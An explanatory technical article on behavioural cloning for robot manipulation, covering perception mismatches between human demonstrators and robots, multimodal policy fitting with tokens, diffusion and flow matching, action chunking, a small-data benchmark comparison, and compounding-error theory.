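# Behavioural cloning from human demonstrations when the learner and the human perceive the task differently

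## What behavioural cloning copies and what it assumes

Behavioural cloning trains a machine to act by copying recorded human behaviour. While a person performs a task, a computer records the machine's sensor readings and the person's actions at each moment. A learning algorithm then fits a rule that predicts the person's action from the sensor readings, and the machine uses that rule to act on its own. Nobody has to specify what counts as doing the task well. The approach belongs to imitation learning, the family of methods that learn behaviour from demonstrations. It is the simplest of them because it uses ordinary supervised learning, the kind that trains an image classifier on labelled photographs.

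People demonstrating a task act on what they see, hear and remember, rather than on the machine's sensor readings. They mostly use the few parts of that information that matter for the task. Cloning works when the machine's input contains those parts in a usable form, but the method does not check whether it does.

### States, observations and policies

The vocabulary comes from the theory of sequential decisions. The *state* is the full condition of the world at one moment, including the angles of the robot's joints, where the objects lie, and how heavy and slippery they are. An *action* is what the agent does next. For a robot, this is usually a motor command or a target position for the arm and gripper. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions over one attempt at the task. A *policy* is a rule that gives a probability distribution over actions for each input. A *reward* is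 a number that scores a single step, and the sum of the rewards along a trajectory scores the whole attempt.

Kroemer, Niekum and Konidaris (2020), in *A Review of Robot Learning for Manipulation*, define robot learning as the search for a policy that maps states to actions so as to maximise the sum of future rewards, with later rewards counting for less. They add in a footnote that most robot problems are described more accurately by a model in which the robot receives only an *observation*, which is whatever its sensors pick up of the state. As Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physical AI*, a camera image can show the shape of a cup but leave its mass, its friction and its contact with the fingers uncertain. The robot's own arm may also hide the cup from the camera as it reaches.

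*An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) divides the field by what is learned from a demonstration. Behavioural cloning learns the map from input to action directly. Inverse reinforcement learning treats the demonstrations as evidence of a reward that the person was pursuing, estimates that reward, and then looks for a policy that scores well on it. Suppose a driver swings wide around a parked van. Behavioural cloning learns to produce a similar steering angle when it receives a similar image. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to learn a large penalty for hitting vans and a small one for straying from the lane, and a planner then uses those penalties to choose the steering.

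Osa and colleagues advise choosing between learning a direct map from situations to actions and learning a reward, according to which describes the behaviour more compactly. Often that is the direct map, but for behaviour that involves planning far ahead it may be the reward. *Aligning Human and Robot Representations* (Bobu, Peng and colleagues, 2024) compares the two approaches. Cloning needs no model of how people make choices, but it copies their mistakes along with their skill and generalises poorly when the situations or the physics change. Reward learning tries to recover the reason for an action, so it can generalise better to new situations, but it requires assumptions about how people make choices and a good deal of data.

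### From ALVINN to factory robots

The best-known early example is ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network), a small network that steered a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University. The first version, described in *ALVINN* (Pomerleau, 1988), learned from simulated road images, each paired with the correct direction of travel. Around 1990, Pomerleau trained the network on a human driver's steering instead.

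In *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau describes training a network to steer a van by copying a human driver. The program shrank each camera image to 30 by 32 pixels and fed it through five hidden units to 30 output units, which represented steering directions from sharp left to sharp right. While the person drove at about four miles an hour, the program trained the network with the current image as the input and the person's current steering direction as the correct output. After about five minutes of driving, the network could follow the same road, including parts it had never encountered, at up to the van's top speed of 20 miles an hour.

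The human driver kept to the middle of the road, so the recordings never showed a recovery from the edge. Pomerleau created the missing cases with software that shifted each image sideways to make 14 more, as if the van were up to 1.75 metres off its line, and adjusted the steering direction to match. The network learned for itself which image features to use. On multi-lane roads its hidden units came to detect painted lines, and on single-lane roads they came to detect road edges and road-shaped patches of similar brightness. Pomerleau describes these as features that correlate with the correct steering direction, which is a weaker claim than saying the driver steered by them. On the roads he tested, the difference did no visible harm.

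Modern large-scale robot control is mainly based on cloning and other imitation learning, according to *Behavioral Cloning Mystery* (Park and Levine, 2026). *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning on the target robot is the default way to adapt the large pretrained networks that map camera images and an instruction to robot actions. At Mimic Robotics and BMW, Chisari, Charalambous and colleagues (2026), in *Video-Action Models for Data-Efficient Industrial Manipulation*, collected about 219 hours of demonstrations from people operating robots remotely, and trained policies for car-factory jobs such as routing wire harnesses and mounting control units.

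### One demonstration, two views of it

Much imitation learning research assumes that the learner and the demonstrator have the same information about the state. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (2022) describes this assumption as usually unstated. In *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022) drop it and ask when imitation is still possible if the two have different sensory inputs. Bobu and colleagues provide notation that makes the assumption easy to state.

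A demonstration passes through the states $s^0, \dots, s^T$. The human $H$ and the robot $R$ go through the same states, but neither observes them directly. The human perceives them through eyes and ears, and the robot through cameras and joint sensors. A single observation rarely determines the state, so $o_H$ and $o_R$ denote everything the human and the robot, respectively, have observed so far.

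People do not act on this raw stream. Bobu and colleagues, drawing on neuroscience and cognitive psychology, assume that a person picks out what matters for the task and combines it into a representation, $\phi_H(o_H)$. Someone who has to judge whether two unfamiliar objects have the same shape will look around both and build a rough three-dimensional model of each. The judgement then rests on the models, and the individual glimpses no longer matter. The robot has a representation too, $\phi_R(o_R)$. It can be the untouched sensor data, a list of features that an engineer wrote down, or the internal activity of a trained network. Each agent acts on its own:

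$$a_H \sim \pi_H(a \mid \phi_H(o_H)), \qquad a_R \sim \pi_R(a \mid \phi_R(o_R)).$$

The training data pair $o_R$ with the human's action but contain neither $o_H$ nor $\phi_H(o_H)$. Fitting $\pi_R$ to those pairs therefore treats every human action as a response to $\phi_R(o_R)$. Bobu and colleagues point out that this is sound only if $\phi_R(o_R)$ accurately captures $\phi_H(o_H)$, or if $\phi_H(o_H)$ can easily be recovered from it.

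"Recoverable" means that some function $f$ gives $f(\phi_R(o_R)) \approx \phi_H(o_H)$ whatever the state. If there is such an $f$, a robot policy that matches the human's also exists. One can write it down:

$$\pi_R(a \mid \phi_R(o_R)) = \pi_H(a \mid f(\phi_R(o_R))).$$

When the human and the robot perceive a task differently, two situations that the human can tell apart can give the robot identical inputs. If the human acts differently in those situations, no policy that uses only the robot's inputs can do the same.

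The word "easily" carries weight as well. If the robot works from its complete sensor history, and the sensors caught everything relevant, then $f$ exists in principle. Learning it is another matter. Bobu and colleagues argue that a policy on such a large input needs a massive amount of varied data before it holds up across environments, more than people can reasonably provide. (They go on to define an alignment score that credits a representation only for what a simple $f$ can recover.)

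Taken literally, the condition is stronger than a single task requires. A driver may notice the colour of the car in front but never act on it, so a robot that cannot detect colour can copy that driver just as well. The learner's observations need to preserve only the part of $\phi_H$ that changes the action, but the recording does not show which part that was.

Bobu and colleagues call it unreasonable to expect human and robot representations to match by themselves in the real world. That seems right as a general warning, although ALVINN shows that luck and a forgiving task can sometimes be enough, since its 960 pixels evidently held enough of what a driver needs to follow a road. Reward learning also requires the representations to match. The person's behaviour reflects a reward computed on $\phi_H(o_H)$, while the robot fits a reward to $\phi_R(o_R)$, so a mismatch produces the wrong reward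 instead of the wrong policy.

The human and the robot may also have different actions available, as when the recording shows a person doing the task with their own hands. If the person controls the robot remotely instead, this difference disappears because the recorded actions are already robot commands.

### How the two views come apart

Osa and colleagues treat differences in what the expert and the learner can observe as something to settle before choosing an algorithm. The learner may miss part of the state, part of what the expert observed, or the expert's control inputs. The expert may also miss part of the state, or may not know what the learner observes. Sometimes the robot has the advantage, because it can record some quantities more accurately and more often than a person perceives them. In their example of a harmful difference, a person walks around an obstacle that the robot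 cannot observe. The robot learns the detour and keeps making it after the obstacle has gone.

The simplest source of mismatch is a difference in sensors. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) gives the example of a driver who can hear car horns, while the dataset holds only visual data, so it includes the driver's response to a horn but not the sound that prompted it.

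Even when the human and the learner have the same kind of sensor, their *viewpoints* can differ. *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (Maniformer Real-World Manipulation Team, 2026) describes an operator who closes the gripper based on a side view, while the data contain only a front view in which the object is hidden, so the gripper in the recording closes for no apparent reason. The same problem occurs on a larger scale in *Learning Coordinated Visuomotor Box-Pushing from Solo Demonstrations* (2026), where an operator could watch mobile robots directly but the policy later had to rely on an onboard camera.

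*Attention* can differ between the human and the robot even when $o_H$ and $o_R$ are nearly the same. Someone carrying a full mug of coffee across a desk attends to the mug's tilt and its distance from the laptop. A camera image contains both, along with the grain of the desk and the light from the window, but the pixel values don't indicate which of these matter more. The robot has received the information the person used, so the gap is between $\phi_H$ and $\phi_R$.

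*Memory* matters when the scene looks the same before and after a step. A cook who has salted the soup does not salt it again, though the pot looks no different. Kadam and Parsa note that most vision-language-action models take in only the current time step, so such a policy cannot tell whether the soup has been salted. People seem to rely heavily on the past. Park and Levine built simulated demonstrators on the hypothesis that human demonstrations are highly non-Markovian, meaning that the next action depends on more than the current state, and used them to reproduce several oddities of cloning from human data. Giving the policy a longer history is an obvious remedy, but it takes more computation, and the policy can learn to rely on past cues that did not cause the demonstrator's action.

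Observations and actions can also be mismatched in *time*. When a traffic light turns red, the driver's foot reaches the brake a moment later, so a recording that pairs each image with the action of the same instant will match the first red frames with a foot still on the accelerator. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) offers some evidence that such lags matter. On Libero-90, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, policies that chose each action from an earlier observation modelled the human demonstrations better. This result does not cleanly separate reaction time from memory, since either would produce it. Equipment can add delays too, if the operator's video lags behind the robot or faulty timestamps shift observations relative to actions by several frames.

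Finally, people act on *knowledge* they had before the recording. For example, they can find the light switch in their own dark hallway without seeing it. They learned where it is earlier, so nothing that they or a camera could observe at that moment explains where the hand goes, and a better camera would not help.

All six can make demonstrations that were consistent for the operator look inconsistent in the policy's inputs when those inputs lack the operator's cues. *What Novice Operators See Changes What the Policy Learns* (2026) observes this effect with multi-fingered robot hands.

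### A block outside the camera's view

The Maniformer team devised a task in which a two-armed robot must pick up a block and place it, using whichever hand is nearer. The block starts outside the robot's field of view, so the only missing information is where it is. A person operates the robot to provide the demonstrations, which the team recorded in three ways.

In the first, the operator stands in the scene, sees the block and reaches for it at once with the nearer hand. The human representation only has to include which side the block is on to determine the choice of arm. The robot's opening image does not contain the block, so it looks the same whether the block is on the left or the right. No choice of $\phi_R$ can extract the side from that image, and no $f$ can recover it. The dataset therefore contains the same opening view followed by a left-arm movement in some demonstrations and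 a right-arm movement in others.

In the second arrangement, the operator's view is aligned with the robot's, which removes the difference in viewpoint. But the operator already knows where the block is and still reaches straight for it, so they again choose an arm before the images contain anything that could explain the choice.

In the third arrangement, the operator makes the robot lean over until the block is in its camera's view, then chooses a hand. A person can finish the task in all three arrangements, so checking whether the demonstrations succeeded would not show which arrangement was used.

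## Fitting a distribution over actions to the demonstrations

Demonstrations can conflict because the operator knew something the camera did not show, as in the block task. They also conflict because people can do most tasks in several ways and rarely do them the same way twice. Fitting has to produce one policy from all of these examples.

### Preparing the data

The recordings first have to line up in time. Gao and colleagues note that cameras, joint encoders and touch sensors run at different rates and with different delays. Whoever prepares the data therefore picks one rate and pairs the sensor readings at each tick with the operator's command.

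Zhao, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware*, built a two-armed robot that records 50 times a second. The operator moves two small "leader" arms by hand, and two larger "follower" arms copy them. The recorded action is the leader's joint positions. When a follower arm presses against something, it stops short of the leader's position, and the gap determines how hard the motors push. A recording of the follower's positions alone would lose the force the operator was applying.

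The next choice is how much of the past to include in the input. Zhao and colleagues' policy, ACT (Action Chunking with Transformers), receives only the current images from four cameras and the current joint positions. Diffusion Policy (Chi, Xu and colleagues, 2023) receives observations from the last few time steps.

A command can be a target position, a change in position or a velocity, and the best choice depends partly on the model. Zhao and colleagues got better results from target joint positions than from changes in joint position. Chi and colleagues found that Diffusion Policy did better with target positions than with velocities, while two older methods did worse. They suspect that target positions make the alternative actions in the demonstrations more distinct, which hurts models that represent alternatives badly.

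### The loss and its minimiser

Write $x$ for the learner's input, meaning whatever part of $o_R$ the engineer feeds to the policy. The network $\pi_\theta$, with adjustable weights $\theta$, assigns a probability to each action given $x$, or a probability density if actions are continuous. Training on $N$ recorded pairs adjusts $\theta$ to minimise the *negative log-likelihood*:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid x_i).$$

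A pair adds a lot to this loss when the policy gives the demonstrator's action a low probability.

Now let $p(a \mid x)$ be the demonstrators' own distribution: of all the moments that give the learner input $x$, the share in which the demonstrator does $a$. As the data grow, the loss approaches

$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[-\sum_a p(a \mid x)\log \pi_\theta(a \mid x)\Big] = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[H\big(p(\cdot \mid x)\big) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big].$$

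The entropy $H$ measures how varied the demonstrators' actions are and does not depend on $\theta$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,\pi) = \sum_a p(a)\log\frac{p(a)}{\pi(a)}$, is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are the same. So with enough data, a flexible enough network and successful training, the policy becomes $p(a \mid x)$.

That distribution averages over everyone who gave demonstrations and over everything they knew that is not in $x$. It includes their mistakes in proportion to how often they made them. The loss also does not constrain what the robot does on inputs that never occur in the recordings, so a low loss alone does not guarantee that the robot can do the task.

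### How squared error averages valid actions

A simpler policy outputs one action, $f(x)$, and training minimises its squared distance from the recorded action. The expected loss splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|a - f(x)\|^2 = \mathbb{E}\,\|a - \mathbb{E}[a \mid x]\|^2 + \mathbb{E}\,\|\mathbb{E}[a \mid x] - f(x)\|^2.$$

Only the last term depends on $f$, and it is zero when $f(x)$ is the mean of the demonstrated actions. Squared error is the negative log-likelihood of a Gaussian (a bell curve) of fixed width, so minimising it is the same method with a policy that can have only one peak.

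Suppose a robot faces an obstacle, and half the demonstrations pass it 0.3 m to the left and half 0.3 m to the right. With right as positive, the mean is 0, which is a collision. Predicting 0 always gives a squared error of $0.3^2 = 0.09$. Predicting 0.3 gives no error half the time and $0.6^2 = 0.36$ the other half, or 0.18 on average. The collision therefore has half the loss of a good path. More demonstrations of the same kind don't fix this, because they only make the estimate of the mean more exact.

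Letting the Gaussian learn its width does not fix the problem. The best fit is centred at 0 with a standard deviation of about 0.3 m, so if the obstacle extends 0.2 m to each side, about half of the sampled paths hit it. A distribution with a narrow peak on each side avoids the obstacle and also has a lower negative log-likelihood.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same risk for a drone that can pass an obstacle on either side. *MARS Policy* (Jia, An and colleagues, 2026) reports this failure in a two-dimensional navigation task, where policies without random sampling sometimes hit obstacles because they averaged valid routes. Sampling from a distribution with two peaks is enough when either side will do, but not when the correct side depends on something the robot cannot observe.

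### Representing several alternatives

One way to allow several peaks is to divide the range of each action into bins and treat each bin as a *token*, like a word in a language model's vocabulary. In the obstacle example, the bins at −0.3 m and +0.3 m each get a probability of one half. A robot with several joints needs a token for each joint, and the model generates them one after another, so the tokens for later joints can match the side already selected.

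Tokens can represent a distribution of any shape, to within the width of a bin, and engineers can train a model to output them with the same software they use for a language model. The drawbacks are rounding error and slow generation. At one token per joint value, two seconds of ACT's commands would take 1,400 tokens (14 joint values at each of 100 steps). Compression reduces that number, but the model still has to generate the tokens in sequence.

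*Flow matching* gradually turns random noise into an action. During training, the algorithm takes a recorded action $a$, draws Gaussian noise $z$ and mixes the two as $a_\tau = (1-\tau)z + \tau a$, where $\tau$ is between 0 and 1. The network receives the mixture, $\tau$ and $x$, and learns by squared error to predict the direction $a - z$. To act, the policy draws fresh noise and follows the predicted directions in small steps from $\tau = 0$ to $\tau = 1$. In *diffusion*, a closely related method, the network learns to predict the noise in a corrupted action, and the policy starts with a random action and repeatedly subtracts the predicted noise.

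These methods also use squared error, but they average only over the recorded actions that could have produced the current mixture. If we rescale the example so that left is −1 and right is +1, a mixture of 0.5 at the halfway point came either from +1 with noise of 0 or from −1 with noise of 2. Under a standard Gaussian, noise of 0 is about 7.4 times as likely, so the average recorded action is 0.76 and the predicted direction is to the right. Positive starting noise ends up on the right and negative noise on the left. As Jia and colleagues explain, several outcomes are possible because the start is random.

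Diffusion and flow policies need repeated computation to produce actions. Chi and colleagues used ten denoising steps on their real robots, which took 0.1 seconds on a desktop graphics card. Jia and colleagues found that the noise also slows training. Their policy injects noise mainly where the demonstrations diverge, which cut computation time by 83% in real-world tests compared with ordinary flow matching. *RoMAN-Flow* (2026) points out that calculating the exact probability of an action under a diffusion or flow policy also takes a lot of computation. This makes it harder to check the likelihood of held-out demonstrations directly.

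Large models can combine action tokens with flow matching. *$\pi_0$* (2024) attached a flow-matching "action expert", a separate set of 300 million weights, to a pretrained vision-language model. Its successor, *$\pi_{0.5}$* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025), learns to predict compressed action tokens in its main training stage because they make training faster. A second stage adds the action expert, because generating tokens one by one is too slow for real-time control. When the robot runs, the model first writes a short subtask such as "pick up the plate", then produces the movement in ten denoising steps.

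### Action chunks and running the policy

ACT, Diffusion Policy and $\pi_{0.5}$ predict an *action chunk*, a short sequence of future actions, instead of a single action. The robot reads its sensors, prepares the input exactly as in training, generates a chunk, executes some or all of it, and reads the sensors again.

Predicting actions in chunks prevents the policy from dithering between paths. A policy that samples each action separately might step left, then right, then left again on its way to the obstacle, whereas a chunk can contain a whole stretch of one path. Chunks also reduce the number of decisions, so errors have fewer chances to build up. Zhao and colleagues varied the chunk length on two simulated tasks, each with human and with scripted demonstrations. Average success rose from 1% with single actions to 44% with chunks of 100, then fell slightly with longer chunks.

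The robot does not react to new observations while it executes a chunk. Diffusion Policy therefore predicts further ahead than it acts, and Chi and colleagues found that executing eight steps before predicting again worked best on most of their tasks. ACT can instead predict a new chunk at every step and take a weighted average of its predictions for the current moment. This *temporal ensembling* added 3.3 percentage points to ACT's success rate. Averaging could bring back the obstacle problem if successive chunks went around the obstacle on different sides, but such switches should be less common because ACT does not sample randomly when it runs.

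ACT handles the variety in human data differently from a diffusion model. During training, a second network compresses each recorded chunk of actions into a "style" variable, which the policy receives along with the observation. This variable can record that a demonstration went left, so the policy does not have to average it with the ones that went right. At run time the variable is set to zero, and ACT predicts one chunk of actions per observation. Removing the variable made almost no difference with scripted demonstrations, but with human demonstrations it reduced success from 35.3% to 2%.

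It is less clear that robots benefit from representing several peaks. *Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues, 2025) compared flow policies with squared-error policies on 28 benchmarks, using the same network architectures for both. The flow policies were more than 5% better on only a handful of tasks, mostly ones that need high precision. The team also tried starting the flow from zero noise, which in the obstacle example would send the robot straight down the middle. On three tasks that seemed likely to have several solutions, starting from zero noise changed the success rate by at most two percentage points.

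Pan and colleagues attribute the remaining advantage to computing the action in several supervised steps, with noise added during training. Their evidence is strong for common benchmarks, where averaging evidently does little damage. It is hard to reconcile with ACT's drop to 2% success without its style variable, unless that result is specific to ACT's network and two simulated tasks. Neither finding changes the fact that averaging paths to the left and right of an obstacle can produce a path into it, so a task with such a choice still needs a policy that can pick one side.

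### Four policies on 12 to 200 demonstrations

Cowling (2026), in *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, tested ACT, Diffusion Policy, $\pi_{0.5}$ and SmolVLA, a smaller vision-language-action model, on a low-cost physical arm. The task was to put a green ball in a basket within 30 seconds and ignore two red balls. One operator recorded 225 demonstrations. Cowling set aside 25, arranged the other 200 into nested sets of 12, 25, 50, 100 and 200, and trained each policy on every set with multiple random seeds. ACT and Diffusion Policy learned from scratch apart from their image encoders, while $\pi_{0.5}$ and SmolVLA started from pretrained weights.

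Every trained model that reached the robot faced the same ten arrangements of the balls. The study scored 1,340 episodes in all, including side experiments. These are the successes in the main comparison:

| Policy | 12 demos | 25 demos | 50 demos | 100 demos | 200 demos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 1/40 | 11/40 | 18/40 | 37/40 | 35/40 |
| $\pi_{0.5}$, whole action expert trained | 16/40 | 28/40 | 27/40 | 30/40 | 29/40 |
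| $\pi_{0.5}$, small adapters trained | 1/30 | 2/30 | 1/30 | 0/10 | 0/10 |
| SmolVLA | 2/40 | 4/40 | 21/40 | 14/40 | 15/40 |
| Diffusion Policy, original recordings | 0/20 | 1/20 | 0/20 | 0/30 | 2/20 |
| Diffusion Policy, idle start removed | 0/20 | 6/20 | 25/50 | 6/30 | 12/30 |

Pretraining helped most when data were scarce. With 12 demonstrations, $\pi_{0.5}$ got the gripper to the ball in 27 of 40 episodes, while ACT did so in 6 of 60. ACT had caught up by 100 demonstrations, and its lead from then on was too small to be sure of with 40 episodes per cell. With more data, ACT first learned to reach the ball and then to keep hold of it. Most of $\pi_{0.5}$'s remaining failures were in grasping.

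The flat stretches in the table do not show that more data stopped helping. Each policy trained for the same number of steps regardless of dataset size, so $\pi_{0.5}$ trained on each frame 31 times with 12 demonstrations but only about twice with 200. The tests were also noisy, with totals differing by two successes on average when Cowling ran the same trained model twice on the ten arrangements. The study covers only one task, and the operator knew which model was running when scoring the episodes, although a later check against the recordings changed only 2% of the scores.

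How $\pi_{0.5}$ was adapted mattered more than the amount of data. The model succeeded in 4 of 110 episodes when only small adapters, which hold 0.07% of its weights, were trained, and in 130 of 200 when the whole action expert was trained on the same data. In a single pilot, a learning rate ten times higher raised the adapter version's successes from 0 to 5 out of 10, so the poor result was probably due to the training recipe rather than to adapters in general.

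Diffusion Policy failed because of the demonstrations, in which the operator typically did not move for the first 2.8 seconds. After training on them, the arm never started in 106 of 110 episodes. Removing the idle frames reduced this to 15 of 150. SmolVLA, which was trained on the original recordings, froze in 94 of 200 episodes.

A policy that exactly copied the operator's behaviour would eventually start moving, because some of those still images come just before a movement. The fitted policies must have assigned far too little probability to starting in the test conditions. The room was dimmer during testing than during recording, and brighter light raised Diffusion Policy's starts from 2 to 16 in 50 episodes but had little effect on SmolVLA's.

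Chunk length may also affect whether a policy freezes. Diffusion Policy and SmolVLA predicted about 1.6 seconds ahead, so early in a recording every action in the target chunk was to stay still. ACT predicted 3.3 seconds ahead, which usually included the first movement, and it never froze. But $\pi_{0.5}$ predicted no further ahead than SmolVLA and never froze either, and Cowling doesn't explain why.

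## Why copying works without a reward, and when the guarantee holds

Cowling trained all four policies on the ball task without scoring them for getting the ball into the basket. Copying works without a score because a robot that behaves exactly as the demonstrator did will do equally well by any standard. A short calculation extends this to imperfect copies.

### One bound for every reward

Let $p_H(\tau)$ and $p_\pi(\tau)$ be the probabilities that the demonstrator and the policy produce the trajectory $\tau$ when both start from the same range of conditions. Suppose some reward gives each trajectory a total score $G(\tau)$ between 0 and $R$, and write $J$ for the expected score. Then

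$$J(\pi_H) - J(\pi) = \sum_\tau \big(p_H(\tau) - p_\pi(\tau)\big)\,G(\tau) \;\le\; R \sum_{\tau:\,p_H > p_\pi} \big(p_H(\tau) - p_\pi(\tau)\big) = R \cdot \mathrm{TV}(p_H, p_\pi).$$

The inequality drops the trajectories the policy produces more often than the demonstrator, since they can only raise the policy's score, and gives all the others the top score. The remaining sum is the *total variation distance*, which is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they have no trajectory in common. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (Cao and Xie, 2026) states the same bound for rewards of at most 1 per step, where $R$ equals the number of steps $H$.

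The right-hand side does not depend on $G$, so the same distance limits the loss whether it is measured by speed, success rate, coffee spilled or any other standard, including ones nobody has written down. No smaller bound is possible without knowing more about the reward, because the loss equals $R \cdot \mathrm{TV}$ when the reward is $R$ for exactly those trajectories that the demonstrator produces more often than the learner does, and 0 for the rest.

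Because the reward is unknown, the distance has to include every difference between the robot's behaviour and the demonstrator's. If a demonstrator always carries the mug along one exact path and the robot carries it 1 mm further left, the distance is 1, the maximum, even if nothing spills. The trajectory also has to include the full state, because matching the recorded images and commands is not enough if the reward depends on something outside the camera's view.

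### How small errors add up over a task

Training scores the policy one step at a time on inputs from the demonstrations, rather than measuring the distance between whole trajectories. Suppose that on those inputs the policy chooses a different action from the demonstrator with probability $\varepsilon$ per step. If both start in the same state and meet the same chance events, their trajectories match until they first choose different actions. The probability that this happens within $H$ steps is at most $H\varepsilon$, so $\mathrm{TV} \le H\varepsilon$. With rewards of up to 1 per step, the loss is at most $H \cdot H\varepsilon = H^2\varepsilon$. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) derived this quadratic growth.

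If a clone has an independent 0.1% chance of error at each step of a 200-step task, its chance of making at least one error is $1 - 0.999^{200}$, or about 18%. If the demonstrator succeeds in 90% of attempts, the clone is therefore guaranteed to succeed in at least 72%. With one point per step, the quadratic bound allows a loss of 40 points out of 200. The expected loss is about 19 points if the first error ruins that step and every later one, and 0.2 points if each error loses only the point for its own step.

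The difference between 19 points and 0.2 depends on what happens after an error. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) explains that a single mistake may lead the policy to observations unlike any in the demonstrations, where it is more likely to make another. This difference between the inputs in the demonstrations and those the policy receives when it acts is called *covariate shift*. The paper shows that the quadratic bound is tight, citing a sequence-prediction example by Kääriäinen in which each output depends on the one before. For 200 steps and an error rate of 0.1%, Kääriäinen's formula gives about 18 expected mistakes, compared with 0.2 if every prediction started from a correct previous output.

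Ross and colleagues also give a smaller bound, $uH\varepsilon$, where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total loss if the demonstrator takes over immediately. When the demonstrator can recover within a few steps, $u$ is small and the loss grows only in proportion to $H$. But this bound requires a low error rate on the inputs the policy itself reaches, which ordinary demonstrations do not contain. Their DAgger algorithm collects the actions the demonstrator would take on those inputs.

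### What log loss changes

The quadratic bound is stated for a fixed error rate $\varepsilon$, but longer demonstrations also contain more examples, which can lower $\varepsilon$ if one network with the same weights handles every step. If the error rate halves from 0.1% to 0.05% as the demonstrations grow from 200 steps to 400, the chance of at least one deviation stays at 18%.

Cao and Xie restate a result from 2024 that makes this precise for log loss, the negative log-likelihood of the previous section. Starting from state $s^0$ and acting on inputs $x^t$, a policy produces a trajectory with probability

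$$p_\pi(\tau) = p(s^0)\prod_{t} \pi(a^t \mid x^t)\,p(s^{t+1} \mid s^t, a^t).$$

Only the $\pi$ terms depend on the network's weights. Minimising the log loss over single steps therefore fits the distribution over whole trajectories, which is the distribution used in the reward-free bound.

The case of a deterministic demonstrator shows why the guarantee doesn't depend on the number of steps. Suppose the learner chooses from a list of $M$ deterministic policies that includes the demonstrator's own. A candidate is eliminated if any demonstrated action contradicts it. A candidate that would deviate from the demonstrator at least once in a share $\delta$ or more of trajectories survives $N$ demonstrations with probability at most $(1-\delta)^N \le e^{-\delta N}$, so the chance that at least one such candidate survives is at most $Me^{-\delta N}$. With a million candidates and 200 demonstrations,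 this bound is about 5% at $\delta = 8.4\%$, whether the task has 20 steps or 2,000.

The loss is therefore at most about $R\log M/N$. When the demonstrator does act at random, Cao and Xie give a rate of $R\sqrt{\log M/N}$, which falls more slowly as demonstrations accumulate. Real networks have far too many possible settings for either formula to predict a success rate, but both show how the loss depends on the length of the task. Sharing weights across steps is essential because, with a separate rule for every step, $\log M$ grows in proportion to $H$, and for per-step rewards the loss again grows quadratically with $H$.

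Experiments with Walker2d, a simulated two-legged walker, and the Atari game BeamRider are consistent with this. As the horizon grew, the clone's loss relative to the demonstrator stayed flat on Walker2d and fell slightly on BeamRider, with rewards scaled so that longer episodes were not worth more.

### Why continuous actions are harder

Both bounds count how often the policy picks a different action from the demonstrator. A robot arm's commands are real numbers, so a clone's commands will almost never exactly match the demonstrator's. By that count, the clone errs at practically every step, even if each error is tiny. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that when the demonstrator is deterministic and actions are continuous, cloning cannot achieve the kind of match that the log-loss result requires. The useful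 measure is then how far the robot drifts from the demonstrator's path.

Small errors can fade or grow. If each step shrinks the deviation by 5% and adds a new 1 mm error, the deviation never exceeds 20 mm. If each step instead enlarges the deviation by 5%, a single 1 mm error would grow to 17 metres after 200 steps if nothing stopped the robot. Engineers call a system *stable* when deviations fade.

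Simchowitz and colleagues prove that stability under the demonstrator's control is not enough to guarantee that cloning works. They consider systems in which disturbances die out quickly, both when left alone and under the demonstrator's control, and demonstrators whose actions vary smoothly with the state. In the worst case, any smooth, deterministic clone makes larger errors in execution than on the demonstration data, by a factor that grows exponentially with $H$.

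The proof uses two possible systems, each with its own demonstrator, and too little data to tell which one the learner faces. Each demonstrator's policy keeps its own system stable but would destabilise the other. Sending no commands would be safe in both systems but would not match the demonstrator. A learner that tries to match the demonstrator risks making one of the systems unstable, and its small errors then grow exponentially. In a simulation of such a system, a network trained with squared error drifted badly, and Diffusion Policy did better, especially with chunks of four or eight actions. Sending no commands gave larger errors at first but eventually did better than every learned policy.

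This is a worst case, and the flat result on Walker2d indicates that some continuous tasks are much easier. But the worst case still rules out a general guarantee for simple policies. Simchowitz and colleagues show that if the system is unstable when left alone, no algorithm that uses only the demonstrations can avoid exponential error in the worst case. Plain cloning is enough if the demonstrations spread widely around the usual path, because they then include the corrections that keep the robot on it.

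### Action chunks, added noise and stability

*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) turns two of these exceptions into methods. If the system is stable without feedback, executing long enough chunks of actions keeps the total error within a constant multiple of the error on the demonstrations, however long the task. While a chunk runs, the policy cannot react to its own deviations and enlarge them, so the system's stability has time to shrink them. Predicting a chunk but executing only its first action does not have this benefit. Many robot arms meet the stability condition because a fast low-level controller pulls the arm towards each commanded position.

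For systems that are not stable by themselves, Zhang and colleagues use software to add small random disturbances to the demonstrator's commands before the robot executes them, but record the original commands. The recordings then show how the demonstrator corrects small deviations, much as Pomerleau's shifted images did for steering. Some demonstrations have to stay undisturbed, since the disturbed ones drift away from the normal path. On a simulated running robot, adding enough disturbance worked about as well as methods that repeatedly collect more data from the demonstrator.

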